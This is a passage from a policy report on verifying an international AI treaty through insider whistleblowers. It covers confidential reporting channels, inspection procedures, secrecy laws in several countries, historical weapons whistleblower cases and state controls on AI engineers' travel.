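These channels assume that employees can reach them. Baker and colleagues plan for a developer or state that blocks or alters messages and punishes the people who send them. Encryption and anonymity software such as Tor won't protect someone who works under a camera or on a computer the employer has tampered with, so the researchers propose in-person meetings. The verification body would secure a building near the developer's offices, and the developer would have to send relevant staff there at regular intervals.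 Every visit would last the same amount of time, so neither the visit nor its length would show who had reported something.

Regular meetings with staff at AI companies would require few interviewers. If the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies each made a half-hour visit four times a year, the meetings would take 10,000 hours, which ten interviewers could cover at 1,000 hours each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has about 100,000 employees and would need 200 interviewers on the same terms. Baker and colleagues would mostly limit visits to the most relevant staff, and suggest that people who aren't closely watched could use Tor.

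With a visit every three months, an employee who discovers a violation would wait about six weeks on average for the next visit. Half an hour may also be too short to describe a complicated project, and staying longer would give the reporter away. Regular visits would work better alongside an inbox like the AI Office's, for those who can use one safely.

An employer could try to defeat the visits by leaving out the people who know most or sending impostors. The verification body could search publications and social media for staff who were left out, check whether each visitor knows what someone in that job should know, and compare the number of staff with what such a project normally needs. Each impostor would also become a witness to the deception. Contractors would be easier to leave out unnoticed, because they rarely appear in publications or staff lists.

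The second feature is for employees who don't know they have seen a violation. Each would confidentially read the parts of the employer's declaration that relate to their work, such as training code or the share of computing given to each project. In one low-technology version, the employer loads this material onto a personal computer. Representatives of the employer and the verification body supervise, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verification body takes only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The body can then use the hash to check that staff saw the same declaration that inspectors received.

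The builder might read that the coding assistant trains only on programming tasks and know that this was false. The cluster engineer might see a compute figure far below what the project had used. But an employer could write a declaration in which every part looked right to the person checking it. For example, if it listed the accounting tasks as tests, the builder would have nothing to correct, and only someone who knew how the tasks were used could expose the lie. Compartmentalisation would make such people rare. The employer's representative in the room might also frighten staff, even without seeing what they typed.

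The third feature protects the employer. A company would resist these meetings if its engineers could hand over model designs, so both sides would agree in advance which questions the verification body may ask and what staff may disclose. Staff could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not take away models, data or code. The developer could ask its employees afterwards whether the interviewers had kept to the agreed questions.

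That last safeguard gives a dishonest employer an excuse to interrogate staff about their visits. The agreement should let the employer ask what the interviewers said but not what the employee answered, though a frightened employee might tell anyway. Staff can also rehearse answers to fixed questions, as Biopreparat's staff did with their manual. The verification body could vary the wording and order, and ask about facts that a script would probably not cover, such as which team received the builder's tasks.

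Baker and colleagues would add training, knowledge tests and public support from industry and political leaders for whistleblowers, but they doubt that this would overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and select loyal staff. According to AIWI's summary, a separate report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes secure, neutral meeting places as a potentially reliable way to hear from insiders, but says intimidation and control of information are likely to limit their value in national security work.

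### From a report to an inspection

Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the builder could report the accounting tasks directly to the international verification body, anonymously if they wished, or through a channel run by their own government. The national channels would have to be able to work with the international one. The government's channel would be a poor choice if officials were protecting the company. Staff who received the report could disclose the builder's identity only when strictly necessary and with protection in place, and an unauthorised disclosure would violate the treaty.

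Concealing a source's name may not be enough to protect them. If only five people knew that the tasks existed, anyone who read the report could narrow the source to those five, however many staff had visited the verification body that month. Before passing the report on, the first officials to handle it should therefore remove details that only a few people knew.

A division of the verification body would then compare the report with other information, including intelligence from governments. The Executive Council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. The draft sets no deadline for these steps. If they took three months, as the AI Office's process might, sixteen H100 chips could complete about a dozen runs at the draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in that time.

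Asking the host government for an explanation first could warn the violator. In 1990 the months of negotiation that followed the complaint to Moscow gave Biopreparat time to clean up. Officials should first check the builder's account against the register of approved plans, and go to the government only when they are ready to ask for access.

The website's draft then requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, whereas the version by Scher and colleagues discussed earlier requires consensus. A majority rule prevents one state from blocking an inspection, but governments could still trade votes or delay a meeting. Members also need enough evidence to decide, and if the accused state has a seat, its representative might see that evidence too. A summary that left out how the information reached the body would reduce the risk to the source.

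If the council agrees, the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. Until then, officials can watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. That might catch someone carrying out chips, but not a manager deleting the list of training tasks. The treaty could require developers to deposit a hash of each training configuration as they create it. Inspectors would then know if a file was missing or altered, although a developer that never deposited the hash of its real configuration would escape this check.

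Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The verification body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors ready, because otherwise the inspected state could stall by rejecting names. The draft leaves unclear who gives the second approval if the body's own analysis, rather than a state's request, led to the inspection.

The inspectors could still expose the builder through their questions. If they asked at once for the accounting tasks, managers would know what kind of person had talked. The inspectors could instead demand the complete task lists of several projects and find the accounting tasks among them. Their arrival would also suggest that someone had talked, since the draft allows these inspections only on credible information. Decoy inspections would break that rule and count toward the limit of 20 a year in each country.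 Routine visits to declared sites would provide better cover, if the treaty's other articles allowed enough of them.

Signatories would also have to offer the builder and their family asylum, travel documents and secure transit. Moving them before the inspection could warn the company, but waiting until afterward would leave them within reach of managers looking for the source. The best time may be just after the call for an inspection, when officials are already watching the site. That would leave about a day to get the family out of the country, so the verification body would need the documents and route ready before the council voted.

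## Reporting a violation by one's own government

An engineer who exposes a company's hidden project may lose a job, but one who exposes a government's may go to prison, because the government can classify the project and prosecute anyone who describes it to an outsider. A state could sign an agreement that requires it to declare all agent training, then use its secrecy laws to silence the staff of an undeclared laboratory. Reporting the laboratory would then be a crime, even though it would help uphold the agreement.

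Secrecy law can also cover private staff. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret by default even when a private researcher produces it. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for restricting dangerous AI research, though they note that its constitutionality is unsettled. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, an engineer with no security clearance could commit a crime by explaining a training method to an inspector. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also forbids governments to share prohibited research, and a state might cite that clause against a whistleblower who described such research in a report.

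### What American, British and Chinese law forbids

The US Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information about national defence to anyone not entitled to receive it, if the person giving it has reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. An international inspector would probably count as not entitled, since the US government decides who is. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, and passing such information to a foreign government can carry a life sentence. Courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian election hacking.

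A 1998 statute gives staff of American intelligence agencies a lawful way to report an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in a classified programme. They can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the statute's definition of an urgent concern. The committees learned of the complaint because the inspector general wrote to them.

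This route could work if one agency was breaking the agreement without Congress's approval. It would be of little use if the president and the committees' leaders had approved the project, because all the listed recipients are inside the US government. The statute also excludes disagreements about policy, so a complaint might fail unless Congress had made the treaty part of American law.

Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without authority, even if no harm results. For most other officials, prosecutors have to prove damage. Parliament passed the act four years after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The judge had told the jury that a belief in the public interest was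 no defence, and *Security Services, Leaks and the Public Interest* (2003) calls the acquittal "something like a perverse verdict".

The leading case under the 1989 act concerns David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5. He left Britain in August 1997, the day before a newspaper published a series of his articles, according to LCCSA, an association of criminal defence solicitors in London. The House of Lords ruled in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) that he could not argue that his disclosures served the public interest. The judges thought the ban on disclosure was compatible with freedom of expression because an officer can ask permission to disclose something and challenge a refusal in court. A jury convicted Shayler that November, and he received a six-month sentence.

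Someone on a covert project who asked permission would identify themselves to the people running it. British courts would be no more likely to create an exception for a treaty than for human rights law, so Parliament would have to write one. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public interest defence, but Parliament did not include one in the National Security Act 2023.

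China's law is the broadest. Article 111 of its Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or person outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but serious cases can bring life imprisonment or death. The recipient need not be hostile, so the law would apply to reports sent to a verification body abroad. China's highest court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security and interests, even if nobody has classified them. In 2023 legislators also widened the Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. An engineer in Shanghai therefore could not be sure in advance that describing a set of training tasks was legal.

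Authorities can also silence someone without a secrecy charge. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* gives the example of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom the Chinese authorities silenced after he warned of a new virus in 2019. The police accused him of spreading false rumours, not of leaking secrets, so an exception to secrecy law would not have protected him by itself.

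### Three people who disclosed state weapons work

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. He secretly photographed the plant before losing his job in 1985, then took his story to London's *Sunday Times*. According to Amnesty International, he said he acted out of conscience, to alert the public to the danger of Israel's nuclear weapons. The Irish Times' *Israel bars Vanunu from leaving for year* reports that his information led analysts to conclude that Israel had produced more than 100 warheads. While the newspaper was preparing the article, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where the secret service abducted him.

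A court tried Vanunu in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He served the full sentence, the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government restricted his movements and his contact with foreigners. Amnesty International (2016) reported that prosecutors charged him in 2016 with breaking these restrictions, apparently over an interview and a meeting with two Americans three years earlier.

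Other governments learned a good deal from the disclosure, but Israel did not change its policy and still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. No treaty would have protected Vanunu, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans new nuclear-armed states, and so was not breaking it.

**Chang Hsien-yi** was deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and had been an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for several years. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, and his wife and children left Taiwan separately. He later said he had feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a war with China. Within months, the United States pressured Taiwan into ending its nuclear weapons work and closing the reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. Chang settled in the United States. Taiwan's military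 sought him as a deserter, and some Taiwanese still regard him as a traitor.

Chang's disclosure had the greatest effect of the three, partly because Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and had already promised not to build a bomb. Taiwan had also ratified the NPT, so he was exposing a real breach. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the treaty nor its inspection system would protect an informant from their own government. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Chang's information protected him instead.

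**Vil Mirzayanov** had worked for more than twenty years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In the 1992 *Moscow News* article mentioned earlier, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed that the institute had created a new class of nerve agents. Russia was then helping to negotiate a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and Mirzayanov thought the government was deceiving its own citizens as well as the West. The article did not give formulas, but security officers arrested him in October. His closed trial began in January 1994, and prosecutors dropped the case that March after protests from foreign scientists and politicians. He later emigrated to the United States.

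Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but never declared the new agents, now known as Novichoks. Attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention's members added Novichoks to its list of controlled chemicals the following year, 27 years after Mirzayanov described them. The convention would not have protected him in 1992 because nobody had signed it yet. Its final text has no provision for informants either.

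Of the three disclosures, only Chang's stopped a programme. He told one government that had both the motive and the power to act, whereas Vanunu and Mirzayanov told newspapers. This comparison favours private reporting, but three cases are too few to settle the matter. The sample is also skewed towards famous cases, since a state may quietly stop a programme after a secret report that never becomes public.

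Famous cases are also the main evidence about punishment. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, a fifth of whom worked in intelligence. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it probably leaves out many whose reports failed.

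### Four ways to protect the person who reports

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, are guidance for people who write secrecy laws. Seventeen organisations and five academic centres drafted them, according to the Whistleblowing International Network. The principles would protect officials and contractors who disclose wrongdoing, such as crimes or dangers to public health. Whistleblowers should normally tell an internal or independent oversight body first, but could go to the public if that body failed to act or if evidence might disappear. Those who did not meet these conditions could still argue in court that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. Under the principles, governments should consider criminal charges only where a leak poses a "real and identifiable risk of causing significant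 harm", in the words of the Open Society Justice Initiative's fact sheet.

The principles are not binding, and a defence at trial helps only after arrest and perhaps months in custody. A judge weighing the public interest may also defer to a government's claim about harm, and a whistleblower could not know in advance how the judge would rule.

In the earliest of the four proposals, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations Charter to include a duty to report. Such a duty would remove that uncertainty and give a defendant a good answer to a charge of treason. But Portnoy (1971) argues in *Arms Control Procedure* that a duty backed by punishment probably wouldn't produce many more reports, because people whose government tells them to do two contradictory things tend to do nothing.

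A model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which the United Nations circulated in 2008 at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia, deals with secrecy law more directly. Its duty to report overrides national security laws and employment contracts. A state could not arrest, prosecute or try anyone for reporting, and a person who lost a case at home because of a report could appeal to the treaty's agency, whose decision would be final. Someone who admitted a violation before the agency learned of it from another source might also escape punishment. That could matter for an AI project, where the best witnesses would have helped to train the agent. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported.

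Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on AI requires governments to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, their family members and their close associates, but it does not require anyone to report a violation. It defines retaliation to include imprisonment, visa cancellation and "civil or criminal actions". It also voids secrecy contracts that would block a report, and requires governments to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families. Mistreating any of these people is itself a violation, for which the treaty's executive council could call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware.

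| Proposal | Duty to report | Protection from prosecution | Asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tshwane Principles | No | Limits on charges and a public interest defence | No |
| Clark and Sohn | Yes | No penalty of any kind | Yes, with family |
| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | Yes | No arrest or trial for reporting | Yes, in every other member state |
| Article X of the draft AI treaty | No | No criminal case in retaliation | Yes, with family |

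Unlike the model convention, Article X does not state that a report overrides secrecy law. A prosecutor could therefore claim to be charging the whistleblower for revealing an unrelated military secret, not for the report. The treaty should adopt the model convention's wording on this point, and each country would then have to amend its secrecy statutes to match.

### The case for an exception and the case against

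Supporters argue that an agreement without an exception would fail where it is most needed. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could gather intelligence inside one another's military facilities, and would allow less intrusive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres. Insiders would be the best remaining source there, but secrecy laws bind them most tightly. If a government could prevent a report by classifying a project, every signatory would have to assume that its rivals were doing so. Even an exception that nobody ever used might deter leaders from starting a project.

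Rotblat addressed the objection that such a clause would infringe sovereignty. He pointed out that countries give up some sovereignty in every treaty. Britain's Parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. He thought a law protecting people who report violations would only back up what the government had already promised on its citizens' behalf.

Portnoy favoured citizen reporting but also set out the critics' argument that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe secrecy laws, and repealing them would not remove the fear of informal punishment or of losing friends. Reports could also reveal lawful military secrets to a rival, which might then demand inspections to spy.

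Portnoy had one surprising piece of evidence that governments might agree. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let the whole population report disarmament violations to an international agency, and Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. He risked nothing by saying so, as no such treaty was close. Portnoy thought the only reliable way to learn how governments would respond was to propose the scheme to them. One indication came later, when negotiators left the Rotblat clause out of the nuclear ban treaty.

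Portnoy also found a weakness in the 1958 poll that Rotblat relied on. Pollsters asked whether people would report "someone" in their country who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Respondents may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own government, so the poll is weak evidence about whether people would break secrecy laws.

Critics also doubt that anyone could police a narrow exception. A spy could claim to have been reporting a violation, and an honest employee could reveal far more than inspectors needed. Chang, for example, exposed a treaty breach while working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. A rule broad enough to protect him might also protect an ordinary spy, but excluding anyone who dealt with a foreign government would have left out Chang, the most effective of the three informants.

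### Whether a confidential channel answers the critics

An exception that covered only reports to the verification body would meet some of these objections. It would not protect someone who went to a newspaper or a foreign embassy, and a spy who also sold secrets would have no protection for the sale. The treaty could limit reports to an agreed list of facts, like the one suggested earlier for company staff, and bar people from handing over files. The body would record each report so that a court could compare the record with the charge. The judge would only have to check what the person had said and to whom, which is much simpler than weighing the public interest.

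These limits would make some reports less convincing. Vanunu's photographs helped persuade the *Sunday Times*, and an employee who could bring no evidence would have to rely on inspectors to find it. That is acceptable if inspections are quick, but not if the accused state can delay them for months.

The objection about rivals is harder to meet. Portnoy wanted to forward reports to the accused state's adversary, which would use its own intelligence to discard the groundless ones. The adversary would see every secret in every report, including the mistaken ones. Scher and colleagues' draft has the same problem. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Read literally, this rule would send a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese laboratory, or an American's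 report about the Pentagon, to both governments. The version of Article X on the website If Anyone Builds It does not include the rule.

An intake office could instead keep the reports and tell governments only what they needed to approve an inspection, such as the address of a building and the type of violation. The record of the European Commission on Human Rights suggests that such an office could reject most reports on its own. By 1970 the Commission had received more than 4,600 petitions and dismissed about 95 per cent without asking the accused government to comment. At that rate, only 25 of the 500 mistaken reports a year imagined earlier would lead to questions to a government. However, human rights officials could often dismiss a petition by reading it, whereas checking a report of a hidden laboratory may take satellite images or intercepted messages that only governments have. The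 office could ask several governments for information about a whole region, so that none of them learned which building had prompted the request.

Secrecy can also leave the person who reports less protected. Foreign protests helped Mirzayanov because his identity and what he had said were public. If he had reported confidentially, the state could have jailed him on another charge without anyone abroad noticing. Portnoy argued that evidence of suppression would indicate a violation, and that the verification body could make informal spot checks for it. To detect suppression reliably, the body would need to stay in regular contact with each person who had reported, ask to meet anyone who fell silent, and treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection.

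With those changes, the exception could work reasonably well in countries with independent courts and amended secrecy laws. An American or British official could check the law in advance, report within its limits and expect a judge to apply it. Such countries might accept the exception if their rivals did too, although they would have to trust the intake office with military secrets. A confidential channel does not solve the problem of a government that signs the treaty and ignores it. That government's staff would have little reason to rely on a legal promise that their own prosecutors could evade, and would need to leave the country before anyone identified them.

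Several existing schemes could help these whistleblowers settle abroad. A 1949 law allows the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, and in 1992 Congress created 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked on advanced weapons. Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States created for foreigners who help prosecute organised crime or terrorism. Congress would probably have to extend the category. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers.

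If only the United States offered visas, China could easily describe every informant as an American agent. The model convention's promise of asylum in every other member state would make this harder, because a Chinese engineer could report to the verification body and settle in a country such as Switzerland without dealing with American intelligence.

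## Controls that keep staff from leaving or talking

Asylum in Switzerland can only help engineers who are able to get there. States that run secret programmes have long controlled where their staff may go and whom they may talk to. China now reportedly applies similar controls to researchers at private AI companies. These controls seem intended to keep technology and talent in the country, but they would also hinder anyone who wanted to report a covert agent project.

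### How weapons programmes held on to their staff

The Soviet Union used almost every known control. Citizens needed an exit visa to travel abroad, and officials could refuse one for years to anyone who had handled secrets. Before a work trip, the traveller's workplace director, Communist Party secretary and trade union head had to sign a reference, and all three could suffer if the traveller didn't return. Delegations usually included someone who reported to the KGB, and spouses and children normally stayed at home. Security officers also vetted employees' relatives, and having a relative abroad could end a career.

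Closed cities extended these controls to daily life. The Soviet Union built ten for its nuclear weapons industry alone. Public maps omitted them, and officials called them by the name of a larger town and a number, such as Arzamas-16. Each had a fence and armed guards. Residents needed a pass to come and go, relatives needed permission to visit, and in the early years many residents couldn't leave even for a holiday. In return, residents had better housing and food than people in ordinary towns. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many residents wanted to keep the fences.

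Closed cities hid their work better than their locations. An American spy plane photographed Tomsk-7, one of the plutonium cities, in 1957. A covert AI project could avoid this weakness because thirty engineers could live and work in a guarded compound that looked from the air like a company campus.

The Soviet authorities also made some people wait so that their knowledge would be out of date when they left. After the Second World War they put captured German and Austrian specialists to work on the bomb, and moved many of them to unclassified jobs for a year or more before letting them go home. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped to develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium, left in 1956 without his notes. He rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and modern centrifuges descend from it. The delay failed because centrifuge designs aged slowly. Knowledge of an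 AI project would age much faster. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a source who had waited two years might describe a cluster nine times larger than the violator would need by then.

Fear for relatives at home can outweigh both money and a defector's own safety, as the case of the Iranian nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri suggests. In 2009 he disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia and later turned up in the United States, while his wife and young son remained in Iran. American officials said that he had given the CIA information and that it had set aside $5 million for him. He went home in July 2010, claiming that the Americans had abducted him, but the officials said he had feared for his family. Iran gave him a hero's welcome, then imprisoned him, and hanged him in 2016.

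Pakistan's controls did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the country's main enrichment laboratory, from travelling widely and supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After his network came to light in 2004, Pakistan strengthened its vetting of nuclear staff, with repeated checks on their finances, families and beliefs. Senior staff often decide who may travel, and they have the best reasons to travel themselves. They also know the most, so controls can be weakest on the sources a verification body would most like to reach.

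### What China has confirmed

China could stop people from leaving even before its latest exit-entry rules. A 2012 law bars people from leaving if a central government department considers them a possible danger to national security or interests. CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* notes that limits on private travel have long applied to senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information.

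A regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 added more specific powers. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no limit on the length of such a ban. People who endanger national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

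Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they can't leave and how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport. Immigration officers may also check a traveller's reason for going, demand documents or electronic data, and turn back anyone who lies. These checks would make a cover story like Ken Alibek's holiday in Kazakhstan riskier.

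Sources disagree about how widely officials will use these powers. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which took the regulation as a sign of how serious China is about "preventing the transfer of key tech and technical knowledge". In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), China's immigration agency says ordinary tourism, study and business trips are unaffected. The Communist Party-owned newspaper also quotes an unnamed police university professor who says officials must find both a breach of the rules and a possible danger. In *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026) find no new general requirement to get approval before leaving.

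Officials may find it easier to identify a breach under new export rules. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including agents, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering exports of these technologies at once, before the list was final, and that the form covers exports made without a contract. If officials treated an engineer's description of an agent's training as an unregistered export, they could use it to keep that engineer in China. This might not work for a small model, since the proposed limits on large models start at 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten, but the draft covers agents separately.

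There is little evidence yet of how officials apply the regulation. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the regulation by 6 November.

### What unnamed sources say about AI staff

The more specific claims about AI researchers come from journalists' unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not confirmed them. The earliest came in March 2025, when The Information reported, according to NDTV, that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they couldn't leave without approval. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had imposed the restrictions. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time, so one office could have held the passports of everyone who understood its models.

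The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that, by May 2026, AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. Officials were now deciding whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. State companies often hold executives' passports, but extending travel limits to private firms was unusual.

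The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reports that companies were asking top engineers to hand over their passports because their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Employees sometimes heard that this was company policy and sometimes that it was government guidance. A state that had promised not to restrict its citizens' movements could use that ambiguity to blame the employer.

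In September the limits reportedly expanded to families. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had notified several people, but the sources didn't know whether the requirement covered the family of everyone on the list. Such a requirement would prevent staff from leaving with their families as Alibek did.

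Chinese authorities have restricted other groups in similar ways. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) criticizes exit bans on activists accused of security crimes and on their relatives. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that people in areas the government associates with online fraud or illegal emigration needed approval from several offices to get a passport.

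The best-known case involves Manus, which develops general-purpose AI agents, the kind of system a tools-only rule would forbid. Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In March 2026 officials summoned its co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. They could still travel within China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter and told reporters to ask the responsible authorities, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部回應「禁止Manus兩名高管離境」* (2026).

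Both men were based in Singapore when they were summoned. If the report is right, someone who has moved abroad is still within reach as long as they are willing to go back. A verification body should tell its sources this plainly and expect those with parents or children at home to be tempted to return.

### Vetting and monitoring at American laboratories

Staff at private American AI companies don't need permission to travel. They would if the government took over their project and classified it, because a 2017 directive requires people with security clearances to get approval for private trips abroad. The State Department can also refuse or revoke a passport if someone's activities abroad are likely to do serious damage to national security. In 1979 it revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's personnel, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.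 Global Times cites such powers to accuse Western critics of a double standard. The comparison is fair for the Chinese regulation, which also requires a decision about a particular person, but not for the reported approval lists, which restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

American companies rely on vetting and monitoring instead. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for some areas, kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection, and blocked unapproved outside connections. Anthropic itself said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that it was limiting how much data could flow out of the systems holding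 them.

Some controls meant to stop theft would barely affect a whistleblower. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. The list of training tasks that would prove a violation might be 100 kilobytes, a ten-millionth of that size, so a cap on outgoing data would let it through. But a log of who opened the file would point to the sender, and fingerprint records would show who was in the room. An employee who reported from memory would leave fewer traces.

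Monitoring can also fail. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. They said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide that he was in China.

### How well the controls work

Controls on staff reduce the opportunity to report and make reporting riskier. The Biopreparat case suggests that they work on most people for a long time, since nobody defected until Vladimir Pasechnik's first trip abroad. The estimated reporting rate of 1 in 3,000 a year therefore already includes the effect of strict controls and need not be lowered again for a state that copies them. Nobody can tell what the rate would have been without such controls.

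Even so, neither travelling with a colleague nor leaving his wife behind stopped Pasechnik from defecting. The controls can't guarantee that a determined person won't defect if the state still needs to send them abroad.

Exit controls do less to prevent reporting than they once did, because staff can send information abroad without leaving. An engineer who builds training environments could name the project and describe its accounting tasks in a paragraph. Confinement now mainly deters such reports by keeping staff within reach of the police afterwards. A state would also have to monitor its engineers' communications, which is hard when their job is to work with networked computers all day.

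The controls also have drawbacks for the state. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times warned that travel limits could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, on the wider effect of visa rules, export controls and travel scrutiny: "What stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the know-how that people pass on by working together. Confinement may also make staff resentful and therefore more likely to talk, though nobody has measured this.

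Losing outside collaboration would barely affect a covert project, since its staff couldn't discuss their work at a conference anyway. The government would still have to decide how many people to restrict. Confining only the 30 engineers on the project would not disrupt the rest of the industry, but foreign colleagues might notice that those 30 had stopped travelling. Joseph Rotblat wanted scientists' organisations to watch for changes like this. Restricting thousands of engineers would hide the 30 among them but disrupt the industry far more. China seems to be moving towards broader restrictions for other reasons, so a new travel ban on a Chinese researcher would be poor evidence of a secret project.

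### What a verification body could ask for

The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It counts "restriction of movement" as retaliation. But retaliation follows a report, and a rule that made every senior AI engineer ask permission to travel would apply before anyone had reported anything. Such a rule probably wouldn't breach the draft, so a separate clause would have to cover it.

That clause could forbid governments altogether from requiring exit approval or holding passports, but governments that fear losing their best engineers would refuse. A more modest version would require them to decide on each trip within a fixed time, give reasons, and tell the verification body whom they had barred. Inspectors could then ask to meet those people. The list of barred staff would also identify a country's most valuable engineers, so the body's intake office would have to keep it from rival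 governments.

Staff need somewhere to talk that their employer doesn't control. Baker and colleagues propose regular visits in a building near the workplace, which would suit people who can't travel, and the treaty could add an annual meeting in a neutral country for those who can. Staff and their families also need a way to leave. Safe-conduct papers would identify informants if only informants received them, so the body would have to issue them to all staff on registered projects and their families, though staff of unregistered projects would get none.

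Most of these measures depend on the state that has the most to hide.

| Measure | Control it counters | What it needs from the suspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exit approval and passport custody | Exit permits | Agreement, and compliance at the border |
| List of people barred from leaving | Secret bans | An honest list |
| Regular visits near the workplace | Monitoring and closed sites | A building, and staff who are free to attend |
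| Safe-conduct papers for staff and families | Relatives kept at home | Border officers who accept the papers |
| Conversations at conferences abroad | Monitoring at home | No consent, but it chooses who travels and can send an escort |
| Online inbox | Closed sites and exit permits | No consent, but it can block or watch the connection |
| Interviews with former staff abroad | All of them | No consent, but it can threaten relatives at home |

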